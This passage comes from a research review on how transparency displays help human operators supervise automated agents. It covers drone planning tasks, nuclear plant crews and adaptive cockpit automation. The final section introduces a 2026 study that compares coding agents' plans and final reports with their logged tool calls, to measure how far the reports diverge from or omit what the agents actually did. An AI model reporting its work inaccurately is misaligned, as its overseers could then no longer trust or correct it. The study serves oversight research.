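The low-transparency display shows the participant the scores, the map, the recommendation and a table of how much weight the Recommender gave each score. To catch the mistake, she has to work out the mission herself. The high-transparency display adds bar charts of the Recommender's calculated scores, with a symbol above a bar for every factor it included. She can see a storm on the map but no storm symbol above the drone's bar, which means the Recommender left the storm out. She has 25 seconds to choose, and afterwards the screen shows whether she and the Recommender were right.

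The extra display shows how the Recommender used the facts about the mission but adds no new ones. In a tenth of the missions where Plan A was right, the Recommender had made a harmless error, so participants who switched to Plan B whenever they spotted an error would sometimes be wrong.

### Scoring the choices

Researchers often score these choices with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people tell right proposals from wrong ones and how readily they accept proposals in general. Accepting a right proposal usually counts as a hit, accepting a wrong one as a false alarm, and turning down a wrong one as a correct rejection.

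The theory assumes that every proposal looks more or less convincing to the operator, and that she accepts all those above some cut-off. Right proposals look more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative c means that she leans towards accepting. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

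d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, 75 right and 25 wrong. These invented results show how an operator might respond to the proposals when using each of three displays.

| Display | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
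|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 66 (88%) | 8 (32%) | 74 | 83 | 1.64 | −0.35 |
| Plan with a persuasive slogan | 72 (96%) | 14 (56%) | 86 | 83 | 1.60 | −0.95 |
| Plan with reasons she can check | 69 (92%) | 5 (20%) | 74 | 89 | 2.25 | −0.28 |

In the first row, z(0.88) is 1.175 and z(0.32) is −0.468. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.64, and halving their sum and reversing its sign gives a c of −0.35.

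With the slogan, she accepts 12 more proposals, but six of them are wrong. She makes no more correct decisions and carries out 14 bad plans instead of eight. Her cut-off has moved, but her sensitivity has barely changed. With reasons she can check, she accepts the same number of proposals as with the plan alone, but she chooses better ones. An experimenter who recorded only the acceptance rate would conclude that the slogan worked and the reasons had no effect.

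### The US Army's planning agents

Much of the early evidence comes from experiments that used the SAT levels to decide what the agent should disclose. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, gave every participant eight missions on each of three displays. In three of the eight, the agent's top recommendation was wrong because the agent hadn't taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received messages with this kind of information before each mission, so an attentive one could know what the agent had missed.

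Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gains over the plan alone, from which the first row follows.

| Display | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

This is close to the ideal result. These average rates give a d′ of roughly 0.8, 1.6 and 2.1, while c stays between −0.17 and −0.34. Participants got better at telling good plans from bad ones and didn't just accept more plans. Statements of uncertainty added almost nothing when the agent was right but helped considerably when it was wrong, perhaps because they showed participants which inputs to doubt most. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload.

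Each participant judged only three wrong proposals per display, so their score for correctly rejecting them could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Participants also trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent was wrong equally often with both.

In the related IMPACT experiments, an agent helps one operator manage a mixed team of vehicles to defend a base. An early evaluation of the interface, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), reported better performance but apparently lower usability when the display included information about uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, all the displays gave reasons for the agent's proposals. Fuller displays added a forecast of each plan's success, and the fullest also stated what the agent didn't know and what it had assumed instead, such as "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly."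 Participants accepted correct proposals most often with the fullest display, but the researchers did not report whether the difference was statistically significant.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied response time, workload and trust calibration in the same kind of task. Tatasciore and colleagues list this experiment among those in which transparency helped people use the agent more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload.

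Summing up their Army research programme in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that performance had "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara, who reviewed five experiments the same year, most of them from this programme, was less sure. She pointed in particular to an experiment by Wright and colleagues, in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while answering messages and watching for threats. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when it added a short reason, such as dense fog, but this improvement disappeared when it also said how old the fog report was.

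User ratings may not show which display best helps operators avoid mistakes. In that experiment, the display with the short reason produced the fewest wrong acceptances, but participants rated it the least usable and gave it the lowest trust scores, slightly below those for the bare recommendation.

### The Western Australia series

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether transparency helps people adjust to more and less reliable agents. They divided 193 students and other local people into four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Its less transparent display showed the final scores and which vehicle it rated better on each. The more transparent display also showed how it calculated the scores, including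 which environmental factors it used and how much each contributed.

This study counted a hit only when a participant accepted a right plan and also said correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Accepting a plan without noticing a harmless error by the Recommender did not count. The researchers used this unusually strict definition because they wanted to know whether people understood why they were accepting the advice.

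On this measure, hits rose from 88% with the less transparent display to 94% with the more transparent one. With the less transparent display, people scored fewer hits with the 65% agent than with the 90% agent. With the more transparent display, this gap was no longer statistically significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse (rejection of correct advice) caused by an unreliable agent. The strict definition of a hit makes this less certain, because an agent that makes more mistakes presumably makes more harmless ones too. Some of the missing hits may have come from people who accepted the right plan but failed to spot a harmless error in the calculation.

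Transparency did not help people catch bad plans. When the agent was 90% reliable, people rejected 67% of its wrong plans with the less transparent display and 65% with the more transparent one. When it was only 65% reliable, people with the more transparent display rejected 76%. The researchers think people checked the more reliable agent less carefully, which would fit the automation conundrum. But they didn't track where participants looked. The more reliable agent also made errors on only 12 missions, and some of those errors were harmless.

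People made correct decisions faster with the more transparent display, taking 13.5 seconds on average compared with 18.0 seconds with the less transparent one. Trust depended on the agent's reliability and not on the display, with average scores of 3.1 out of 5 for the agent that was 90% reliable and 2.3 for the one that was 65% reliable. Designers should hope for this result, because the display didn't make the agent any more reliable.

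The 2024 experiment used the simpler definition of a hit and an agent that was right 75% of the time. Each of its 131 student participants completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one.

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
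| Bias (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every measure in the table improved significantly except the rejection of wrong proposals, though the shift in bias could be considered a drawback. Participants decided correctly about 87% of the time with the high-transparency display and about 83% of the time with the other. Someone who accepted every proposal would have been correct 75% of the time.

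Before using the Recommender, the same students had done 20 practice missions without it. They got about 83% right, taking around 14 seconds each. With the less transparent display, the agent therefore saved them a couple of seconds but apparently made them no more accurate than working alone. They did better than that only when they could see its calculations. (The comparison is rough, because they would probably have improved with more practice.)

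Tatasciore and colleagues warn that transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the agent, as it had in two of their group's earlier experiments. This is less worrying than it sounds, because people accepted more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. The formula for c, the measure of this inclination, counts any rise in acceptance as a shift towards agreement.

Some leaning towards agreement is also sensible when the agent is right three times out of four. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the value of c that produces the most correct decisions is ln(0.25/0.75) / d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a d′ of 2.15, this is about −0.5, so the students, at −0.39, were slightly too sceptical. The best value changes if carrying out a bad plan does much more harm than turning down a good one, as it may well in a military operation. An operator in that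 position should want the extra sensitivity to help her reject bad plans, which it did not do here.

### Telling the operator how confident the agent is

An agent can also show how likely it is to be right. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the participants saw every proposal from the Recommender labelled as either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident proposals and 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones were right.

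The confidence labels made no overall difference to how well participants told right proposals from wrong ones. Average sensitivity was 1.98 for people who saw the labels and 1.99 for people who didn't. Those who saw them did take them into account, and were appropriately more willing to accept proposals marked "highly confident" than those marked "somewhat confident". They accepted 91% of the right proposals with the first label and 87% with the second, and rejected 64% of the wrong proposals with the first label and 74% with the second.

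Labels like these can improve decisions only slightly. According to the signal detection model, an operator with a d′ of 2 who always chose the best cut-off would make about 87 correct decisions in 100 without the labels and about 89 with them. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped for a larger benefit, because a "somewhat confident" label might prompt people to study the agent's reasons more closely. People took longer over those proposals but were no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones, even when the reasons were on the screen.

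Confidence displays have worked better elsewhere. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft and a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. These pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. As Tatasciore and colleagues point out, the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. Pilots could therefore do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice, and some reported doing this, although it meant rejecting some correct advice. The Recommender's "somewhat confident" proposals were still more likely to be right than wrong, so operators could not do well by rejecting them all.

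The format of the confidence information probably matters less. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with an aid that expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. None of these formats improved their use of the aid. Graded alarms have helped people who were doing a second task at the same time, perhaps because they had less opportunity to check the alarm themselves.

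The Western Australia group has also tried to correct operators' trust directly. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust in the agent was inappropriate, the system told them to take their time and check the display carefully. This advice did not make their use of the agent more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. The transparent display again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. Unlike a general reminder to be careful, a missing storm symbol helps an operator identify which proposal is wrong.

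### Reasons an operator can check

The agent's reasons seem to help in these tasks because participants can compare them with other information they have. In Mercado's experiment, participants had messages about facts that the agent had not considered. In the Western Australian task, the agent mishandled facts that were also on the participant's map. In both cases, participants could look for the one place where the agent's account and the facts disagreed, instead of solving the whole problem again.

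This works only if the reasons shown are the ones the agent used. The Western Australian charts show the calculation that produced the advice, including its mistakes. If the designers had drawn the charts from the map instead, a storm symbol would have appeared above the drone's bar even if the Recommender had not counted the storm, so the chart would have looked more complete while hiding the error.

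Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, tested reasons that were much harder to check. Participants moved a ship around a screen and tried to work out which of six others was hunting or shadowing it. After the first five moves, an aid highlighted its main suspect. Half the participants also saw a statement that the suspect had been shadowing them for, for example, 13 of the last 15 moves, which they could check only by remembering all those moves.

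The researchers analysed the results of 126 people recruited online. The aid by itself was right 87% of the time, and people using it got 75% of the answers right. Adding reasons made no significant difference to their accuracy, but it raised their trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. When the aid was wrong, people agreed with it 68% of the time without reasons and 74% of the time with them, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

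Participants apparently read the statement, since they paused for longer when it first appeared. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task left participants too little working memory to use it. They also suggest that the statement may have told participants little, because people who had picked the right ship already identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. Both explanations are plausible and compatible with the idea that operators need reasons they can check. The experiment didn't test that idea, because it didn't compare checkable reasons with uncheckable ones.

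Giving operators reasons they can check may not be enough either. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara, Loft and others, also on managing unmanned vehicles, making the agent more transparent led people to reject less of its wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues infer that people do not always process the extra information well enough to check the advice. A detailed chart may reassure someone who only glances at it, much as the slogan did in the invented example.

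Results on speed also conflict. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which operators classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but took longer and had a higher workload. Gegoff and colleagues attribute their own participants' faster decisions to icons and bar charts, whereas other experimenters have mostly presented the agent's reasons as text. This is consistent with the fact that people can spot a missing symbol faster than they can read a paragraph. It doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because Mercado's display used text as well as graphics and didn't slow anyone down.

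### What the laboratory task leaves out

The participants in the Western Australian experiments were mostly students aged about 20 who had learned the task that day, and their sessions lasted two or two and a half hours. Professionals have different skills and motivation, and over months of working with an agent they may develop habits that a short session cannot reproduce. The students also had only one task in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, whereas someone managing real vehicles must handle several demands at once.

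The task favours transparency. One screen shows, in numbers, everything a participant needs to find the right answer. Plan B is always available, so rejecting the agent's advice takes no more effort than accepting it. In the 2024 experiment, whenever Plan A was wrong, Plan B was right. Unlike the students, a real operator who rejects a plan may have to think of another one under time pressure, which gives her a reason to accept a doubtful proposal.

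The students also learned after every mission whether the agent had been right. This quickly gave them an accurate idea of its reliability, which many operators never get. An operator who sends the drone and finds nothing, for example, can't tell whether the ground vehicle would have done better.

The agents were wrong far more often than most organisations would accept, because the experiments needed enough wrong proposals to measure how well operators caught them. Each student in the 2024 experiment saw 25 wrong proposals per display. An agent that errs once in 100 missions would need 2,500 missions to produce that many. Experiments of this design therefore provide little evidence about agents that are nearly always right, for which the automation conundrum predicts the worst lapses in checking.

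Tatasciore and colleagues note that researchers testing experts in more realistic simulations, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have also generally found that transparency improves performance. However, experts in these settings often watch a system that is already acting and must decide for themselves when to intervene, rather than answering proposals one at a time.

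## Experiments in which operators supervise a running system

An operator who supervises a running system has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the automation is dealing with it, and take over if it isn't. She usually has other work to do, and the system carries on if she does nothing. She doesn't get the cue that a decision is due, which an agent gives when it proposes an action and waits for her answer.

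Reading about the agent can interfere more with a supervisor's task than with the task in the accept-or-reject experiments, where reading the agent's reasons was part of making the decision. A supervisor who spends five seconds reading about the agent is not watching the plant or the aircraft, and something may go wrong in that time.

Experimenters also need different measures, because without a list of proposals they can't count right and wrong acceptances. They stage faults and record whether and how fast people respond, or they freeze the simulation and ask participants what is happening. Van de Merwe and colleagues separate supervision from pure monitoring, in which participants watch an agent but never have to intervene. A monitoring experiment can show that people understood the agent, but not that they would have stepped in at the right moment.

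### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. The first two dealt with the plant's many small pieces of automation, such as controllers, which keep a pressure or tank level near its target, and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions are met. If a valve won't open, the cause may be a fault or an interlock working as intended, and a conventional display may not show the operator which.

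Van de Merwe and colleagues describe how the researchers made the automation's activity visible. Displays showed what the automation was doing beside the component concerned, separate screens showed individual controllers and programs in detail, and spoken and visual messages reported automatic activity.

This helped the crews respond faster to both minor and major upsets, detect more deviations such as alarms, and get further with tasks such as completing a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex. These results deserve more weight than most in this field because the participants were professionals working with a realistic copy of their own equipment.

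The effect on situation awareness depended on what the messages contained. In the first experiment, the messages named the failed equipment but not the cause, and crews' ratings of their own situation awareness didn't change. The second experiment compared crews who heard no spoken feedback, crews who heard what had happened, and crews who also heard the cause. To give an invented example, the second group would hear "Pump 2 has stopped" and the third would hear "Pump 2 has stopped because its oil pressure was low". Only feedback that included the cause raised the ratings.

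Both experiments used SART, the questionnaire on which operators rate themselves, so this is evidence only that the crews felt better informed. The result is still useful to designers, because an operator who hears that a pump has stopped has to find out why before she can decide what to do. The second message saves her that step, and speech leaves her eyes free.

In the third experiment, an agent ran the plant by carrying out the operating procedures itself, including a start-up from cold. The crew watched and intervened if the agent was interrupted. Some crews had to work out what it was doing from the plant's temperatures, pressures and other readings. Others had two extra screens, which showed the current part of the sequence, any alerts, the remaining actions, and a history of what the agent had done.

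This display brought no clear benefit, although it is good by the standards of the SAT model because it covers what the agent is doing and what it will do next. Workload, situation awareness, task success and the crews' ratings of their own performance were much the same with and without it. With the extra screens, crews also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked the information in front of them less.

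Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews couldn't watch the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. Another possible explanation is that a tidy list of completed steps reassured the crews and made checking seem unnecessary. Checking less saves effort if the list is always right, but missed deviations are a real problem.

The experiments can't show which explanation is correct, because several things changed between the second and the third. The automation ran the whole plant instead of single components, the information about it moved to dedicated screens, and the crews mostly watched instead of operating. A cleaner test would use the same agent throughout and vary only where its next step was displayed. One group would see it beside the valve the agent was about to open, and another would see it on a separate screen.

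Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency works for component-level automation, but that developers shouldn't assume it works for agents. This is a fair reading of their results, but it is awkward for the theory because most of the recent proposals are about agents.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) also considered the opposite policy in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a later report for the US Department of Energy. If automation is fail-safe, it could run unseen in the background and leave operators free for other work, but it is difficult to know whether it is fail-safe. The report's main example of automation that its makers deliberately hid is MCAS, the flight-control function in the two 737 MAX crashes.

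### Watching a robot in the squad

The US Army's Autonomous Squad Member, the small supply-carrying robot described earlier, gave researchers a simpler case. Participants watched a video feed of the robot moving with its squad, and they also watched the surroundings for threats. A display beside the feed used icons and colours in place of text. Each transparency setting added more of the following:

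- its state, such as a battery indicator
- its goal, such as a numbered waypoint on the map
- its reason, such as a clock icon to show that saving time was its priority
- its projection, such as a red box beside the clock to show that it expected to lose time
- its uncertainty, marked by a light red border around an icon

Van de Merwe and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, participants with the fuller display answered more questions correctly about why the robot was acting as it was and what would happen next. They also looked at the display for longer at a time, which suggests they had more to take in. This is roughly the result the SAT model's designers hoped for, with a modest drawback.

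It didn't hold up well. In another experiment, the display explained the factors behind the information that participants could already see, and this made no difference to their situation awareness. The one monitoring experiment that measured situation awareness, workload and performance together found no effect on any of them, including how well participants detected targets around the robot. Skraaning and colleagues also point out that several of the predictions in Selkowitz and colleagues' 2016 experiment failed, and they describe the effects that did appear as small. (The figures they print for these effects, 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, would be very large, so this is probably a misprint.)

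The Army team was more positive. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) wrote that operators performed better and calibrated their trust better as agents became more transparent. But they were summarising two projects, the squad robot and the IMPACT planning agent. The claim about performance fits IMPACT much better, because its operators had plans to accept or reject. People watching the squad robot never had to correct it, so there was little performance to improve.

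Two other sets of experiments did require people to intervene, and they had different results. Guznov and colleagues (2020) had participants watch a simple robot and put it back on course when it strayed. The robot reported what it saw and did in messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding the purpose of the turn, which was to avoid a collision, didn't improve situation awareness or performance, probably because people who could see the obstacle and the turn could already infer it. The addition raised workload ratings, mainly on the scale for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

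Chen, Campbell and colleagues (2014 and 2015), a different group from the Army's, had participants search for items with several drones and steer the drones around hazards by hand. Each drone could report what it could still do and what it needed, for instance "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". These reports improved situation awareness, lowered workload and helped participants find more of the items. Unlike the remark about avoiding a collision, this message contains information the operator couldn't easily see and a request for specific help.

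### Two displays and two kinds of handoff

The most direct challenge to transparency for supervisors comes from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. In its report 2026-02, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues advise designers to make opaque displays the default in Army cockpits.

They were studying adaptive automation, which takes over tasks when the pilot has too much to do and gives them back when he has too little. Handoffs of control between pilot and machine are much more frequent than with an ordinary autopilot, which stays on until someone switches it off. In a forced handoff, the system takes or returns the task without asking. In a voluntary one, it suggests the change and the pilot decides.

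The same laboratory had reviewed the research on such systems a year earlier. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) recommended transparent decision-making and clear signals of when and why control was shifting between operator and automation. The researchers therefore predicted that transparency in the new experiment would lower workload and raise situation awareness and trust.

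The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They sat at a desktop computer and did four tasks at once:

- put out any of four warning lights within five seconds by pressing the matching button
- listen for their own callsign on the radio and set the frequency they heard
- keep a drifting circle on a target with a joystick
- keep two leaking fuel tanks near the right level by switching pumps, some of which failed for ten seconds at a time

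The automation could take over any of these tasks. It scored about 80% on three of them and 85% on the joystick task, a little better than a beginner, so handing everything over wasn't the best strategy.

A real adaptive system would have to infer the pilot's workload from signals such as heart rate, which are noisy and vary from person to person. The researchers avoided this problem by using a model of how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. They had calculated a workload score for each of the 192 combinations of tasks, so the program always had a score for the current moment. It had the script of the flight, so it could forecast the score five seconds ahead. The program picked the task whose removal would help most when the score rose above a red line, and a task to give back when the score fell below a green line.

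Suppose a radio call comes in while a fuel pump is failing, the score crosses the red line, and the program picks the radio. The four conditions then differ as follows.

| | Voluntary handoff | Forced handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque display | The radio's switch turns red. The pilot decides whether to hand the radio over. | The automation takes the radio. The pilot can't prevent it or take the radio back. |
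| Transparent display | The same, and a panel shows the workload score above the red line. | The same, and a panel shows the workload score above the red line. |

The "transparent" display was the ordinary screen with one panel added on the right. The panel showed a graph of the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, and it let the pilot partly adjust how the automation made decisions. In Lyons's terms, most of this is robot-of-human transparency, because it shows the system's assessment of the pilot.

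The researchers do not mention the panel showing how the automation was doing the tasks it had taken over, such as which frequency it had set. Pilots could see this in every condition because the four tasks stayed on the screen, and they heard a burst of static when the automation had set the radio wrongly. The "opaque" display therefore hid why the automation took or returned a task, but pilots could still see the automation's work.

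### Reported results and the averages behind them

Each pilot flew each of the four combinations for ten minutes. Vogl and colleagues grouped their many measures under workload, situation awareness and trust, and tested each group as a whole. They report effect sizes as η², which runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of variation in the results that a factor accounts for.

They summarize three main findings. Transparent displays raised workload (η² = .35). Opaque displays gave better comprehension and projection, the understanding and forecasting parts of situation awareness (η² = .29). Trust varied with the handoff method (η² = .34) but not with transparency. They judged the opaque display with voluntary handoffs the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs the worst.

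The averages in the same report don't support the first finding, and they support only half of the second. The researchers put a minus sign in front of some scores so that a larger number would always mean more workload or more trust. The table below removes the minus signs.

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
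| Workload rating during the flight (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Pilots rated their workload practically the same with both displays. Their pupils, which widen with effort, widened slightly less with the transparent display, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers tested the ten measures in the workload group one at a time, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays, and both were better with the transparent one.

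The most likely explanation is that Vogl and colleagues misinterpreted the minus signs in their own data. Efficiencies of 0.62 and 0.76 became −0.62 and −0.76. Since −0.62 is the larger number, it should count as more workload and worse multitasking. They seem to have read it as better multitasking, and so credited the opaque display with an advantage that belonged to the transparent one. The η² of .35 couldn't have alerted them to the error, because it measures how much the conditions differ and not which is better.

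The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. Comprehension was somewhat better with the opaque display, as the summary claims, but projection was more than twice as good with the transparent one. The formula the researchers derived to distinguish the two displays also links the opaque display to poorer projection, because it gives projection a negative weight and opaque flights scored higher on the formula. At one point in their conclusion, the researchers credit transparency with supporting projection.

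The summary fits neither the table nor the weights in the formulas, which are consistent with each other. The table could still be wrong and the summary right, and only the raw data could settle this completely.

The gain in projection may not mean much. The researchers' example of a projection question is "How many seconds until the next subjective workload prompt?" These prompts came every 30 seconds and were unrelated to what the automation would do next. A graph that moves steadily across the screen may simply have helped pilots keep time. If the other questions were similar, the experiment provides little evidence about whether pilots could foresee a handoff.

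### What could have made the panel a burden

The transparent display seems to have had some drawbacks. Comprehension fell, and pilots looked back less often at the joystick and fuel tasks. This has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different advice.

The simplest explanation is that the panel was one more thing to look at. A warning light stayed on for only five seconds, so a pilot who spent two seconds on the graph had three left. The eye-tracking data fit this, since looking at the panel left less time to look at anything else. But serious distraction should have lowered pilots' scores, and they scored about 80 on the joystick task with either display and slightly better on the lights with the panel on. The experiment also had no condition in which the extra panel showed something irrelevant, so it can't separate the effect of having a panel from the effect of what was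 on it.

The second explanation is that the task was artificial. The score on the graph came from a model of the tasks, not from the pilot, so the same tasks would have produced the same overload score whether the pilot was coping easily or struggling. The graph accurately showed why the automation acted, because the automation used the same score. But an experienced aviator may have found it a poor measure of how busy he was, and had little reason to study it. Misunderstanding the automation also had no serious consequences in the experiment. A pilot who did so lost some points, whereas the Asiana crew's aircraft lost airspeed. The experiment could therefore detect the disadvantages of reading a display much more easily than those of not having one.

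A third possibility is that the panel gave pilots reasons they had little use for. A pilot can use the workload score to make his decision in a voluntary handoff, but in a forced one the automation takes the radio whether or not he agrees with its reasons. If this is right, the panel should have done more harm in forced handoffs than in voluntary ones.

Comprehension fits this pattern. When the panel was on, it dropped from 0.70 to 0.57 with forced handoffs but only from 0.85 to 0.82 with voluntary ones, and the difference between the drops was statistically significant. The share of time that pilots spent looking at the fuel task while the automation was running it also rose more with forced handoffs (from 18% to 33%) than with voluntary ones (from 12% to 14%), but this difference could be due to chance. Projection did not fit the pattern, since it improved most with forced handoffs. On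 balance, the third explanation has the best support of the three, but only one clear result supports it.

This explanation also fits the other experiments. The drones' requests for help gave operators something to do, and they performed better. The robot's message about avoiding a collision required no action from operators and added to their workload. The nuclear agent's history of completed steps falls somewhere between these two cases.

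### Voluntary handoffs and trust

The case for voluntary handoffs looks stronger than the case for opaque displays. Average comprehension was 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones, a larger difference than transparency made. Pilots also scored much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs.

The questions may explain part of this. Vogl and colleagues give this example of a comprehension question: "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?" A pilot who pressed the switch himself will find this easier to answer than one whose tasks were automated and handed back without his doing anything. The question still tests something useful, since the crew of Asiana flight 214 didn't know who was responsible for what. But the result shows only that pilots remembered their own decisions, not that they understood the automation.

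The finding about trust is weaker than it looks. Pilots rated the automation about the same on the questionnaire in all four conditions. When the researchers tested the measures one at a time, the only significant difference was in how much pilots looked at the fuel task while the automation was doing it. They looked at it about twice as much after forced handoffs.

The researchers infer more trust when pilots watch the automation less. This is reasonable, but they also call this trust better calibrated, which their measures can't show. The automation scored only about 80%, so watching it was sensible. Pilots with voluntary handoffs could also choose which tasks to hand off, and may have chosen those they thought needed the least watching. To measure calibration, the researchers would have had to count how often pilots took a task back when the automation was doing it badly. Pilots with forced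 handoffs couldn't take tasks back at all.

Voluntary handoffs only work if the pilot can respond. The unconscious F-16 pilot whom Auto GCAS saved could not have approved a suggestion. Vogl and colleagues accept this limit and would keep forced handoffs for emergencies, with a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to retake control.

### Should displays be opaque by default?

Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs for normal operations. They would show the automation's reasons mainly in training, in quieter phases of flight, or when the pilot asks.

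The recommendation to default to opaque displays doesn't follow from their data. It rests mainly on the claims that transparency raised workload and harmed projection, but their own averages for both were in the opposite direction. The remaining evidence for it is a modest loss of comprehension, mostly with forced handoffs, which they advise against anyway. With voluntary handoffs, the transparent display barely reduced comprehension, and pilots multitasked better with it.

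Even if the summary were correct, it would apply only to the panel tested. A graph of the pilot's estimated workload is very different from a message that the autopilot is running out of rudder or that nothing is controlling the airspeed. Every pilot in the experiment could watch the automated tasks directly, so the results can't show that pilots would be fine without such messages. The researchers acknowledge that they had a small sample, compared only two settings of a feature that can have many, and used a simulation without the complexity or stakes of real flying. They call for tests in better simulators and in aircraft.

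The evidence better supports a narrower recommendation, that designers should be wary of giving a busy supervisor a separate, permanent screen about the agent, particularly if she can't act on what it shows. The third nuclear experiment, which used professional crews and a far more realistic task, also supports this. The first two show that designers should instead put the information beside the thing it concerns and give the cause along with the event.

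The experiment with the aviators did not test showing reasons on request, which sounds like a sensible compromise. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much the automation disclosed, and these people used the automation no more accurately than people with a fixed setting. Supervisors also have to suspect a problem before they ask about it. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, could have walked into the chart room and read the letters DR on the GPS receiver at any time in those thirty hours.

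## Whether language-model agents describe their own work accurately

In the experiments described so far, designers decided what the agent's display would show, but an agent built on a language model writes much of its display itself. A coding agent often states a plan before it starts, comments on its work as it goes, and summarizes what it did at the end. The same model chooses the actions and generates all of this text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches the actions.

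A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to read or change a file or run a command. That software, not the model, logs each call, so a user or researcher can check the agent's account of its work against the log.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) made this comparison for 5,851 coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues gathered from open-source developers (*SWE-chat*, 2026).

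Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They sorted tool calls by fixed rules. For the agent's prose, they first used a language model to pick out the actions the agent said it would take and the claims in its final report. Each session then had up to three sequences of steps: the plan P, the log L and the report R.

The measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, ignoring other steps in between. Vertical bars around a sequence mean the number of steps in it.

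Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Omission = 1 − (number of log entries that a claim refers to) / |L|

Repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in the planned order, and 1 if it carried out none. Omission is the share of logged actions missing from the report. The repair index is positive when the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

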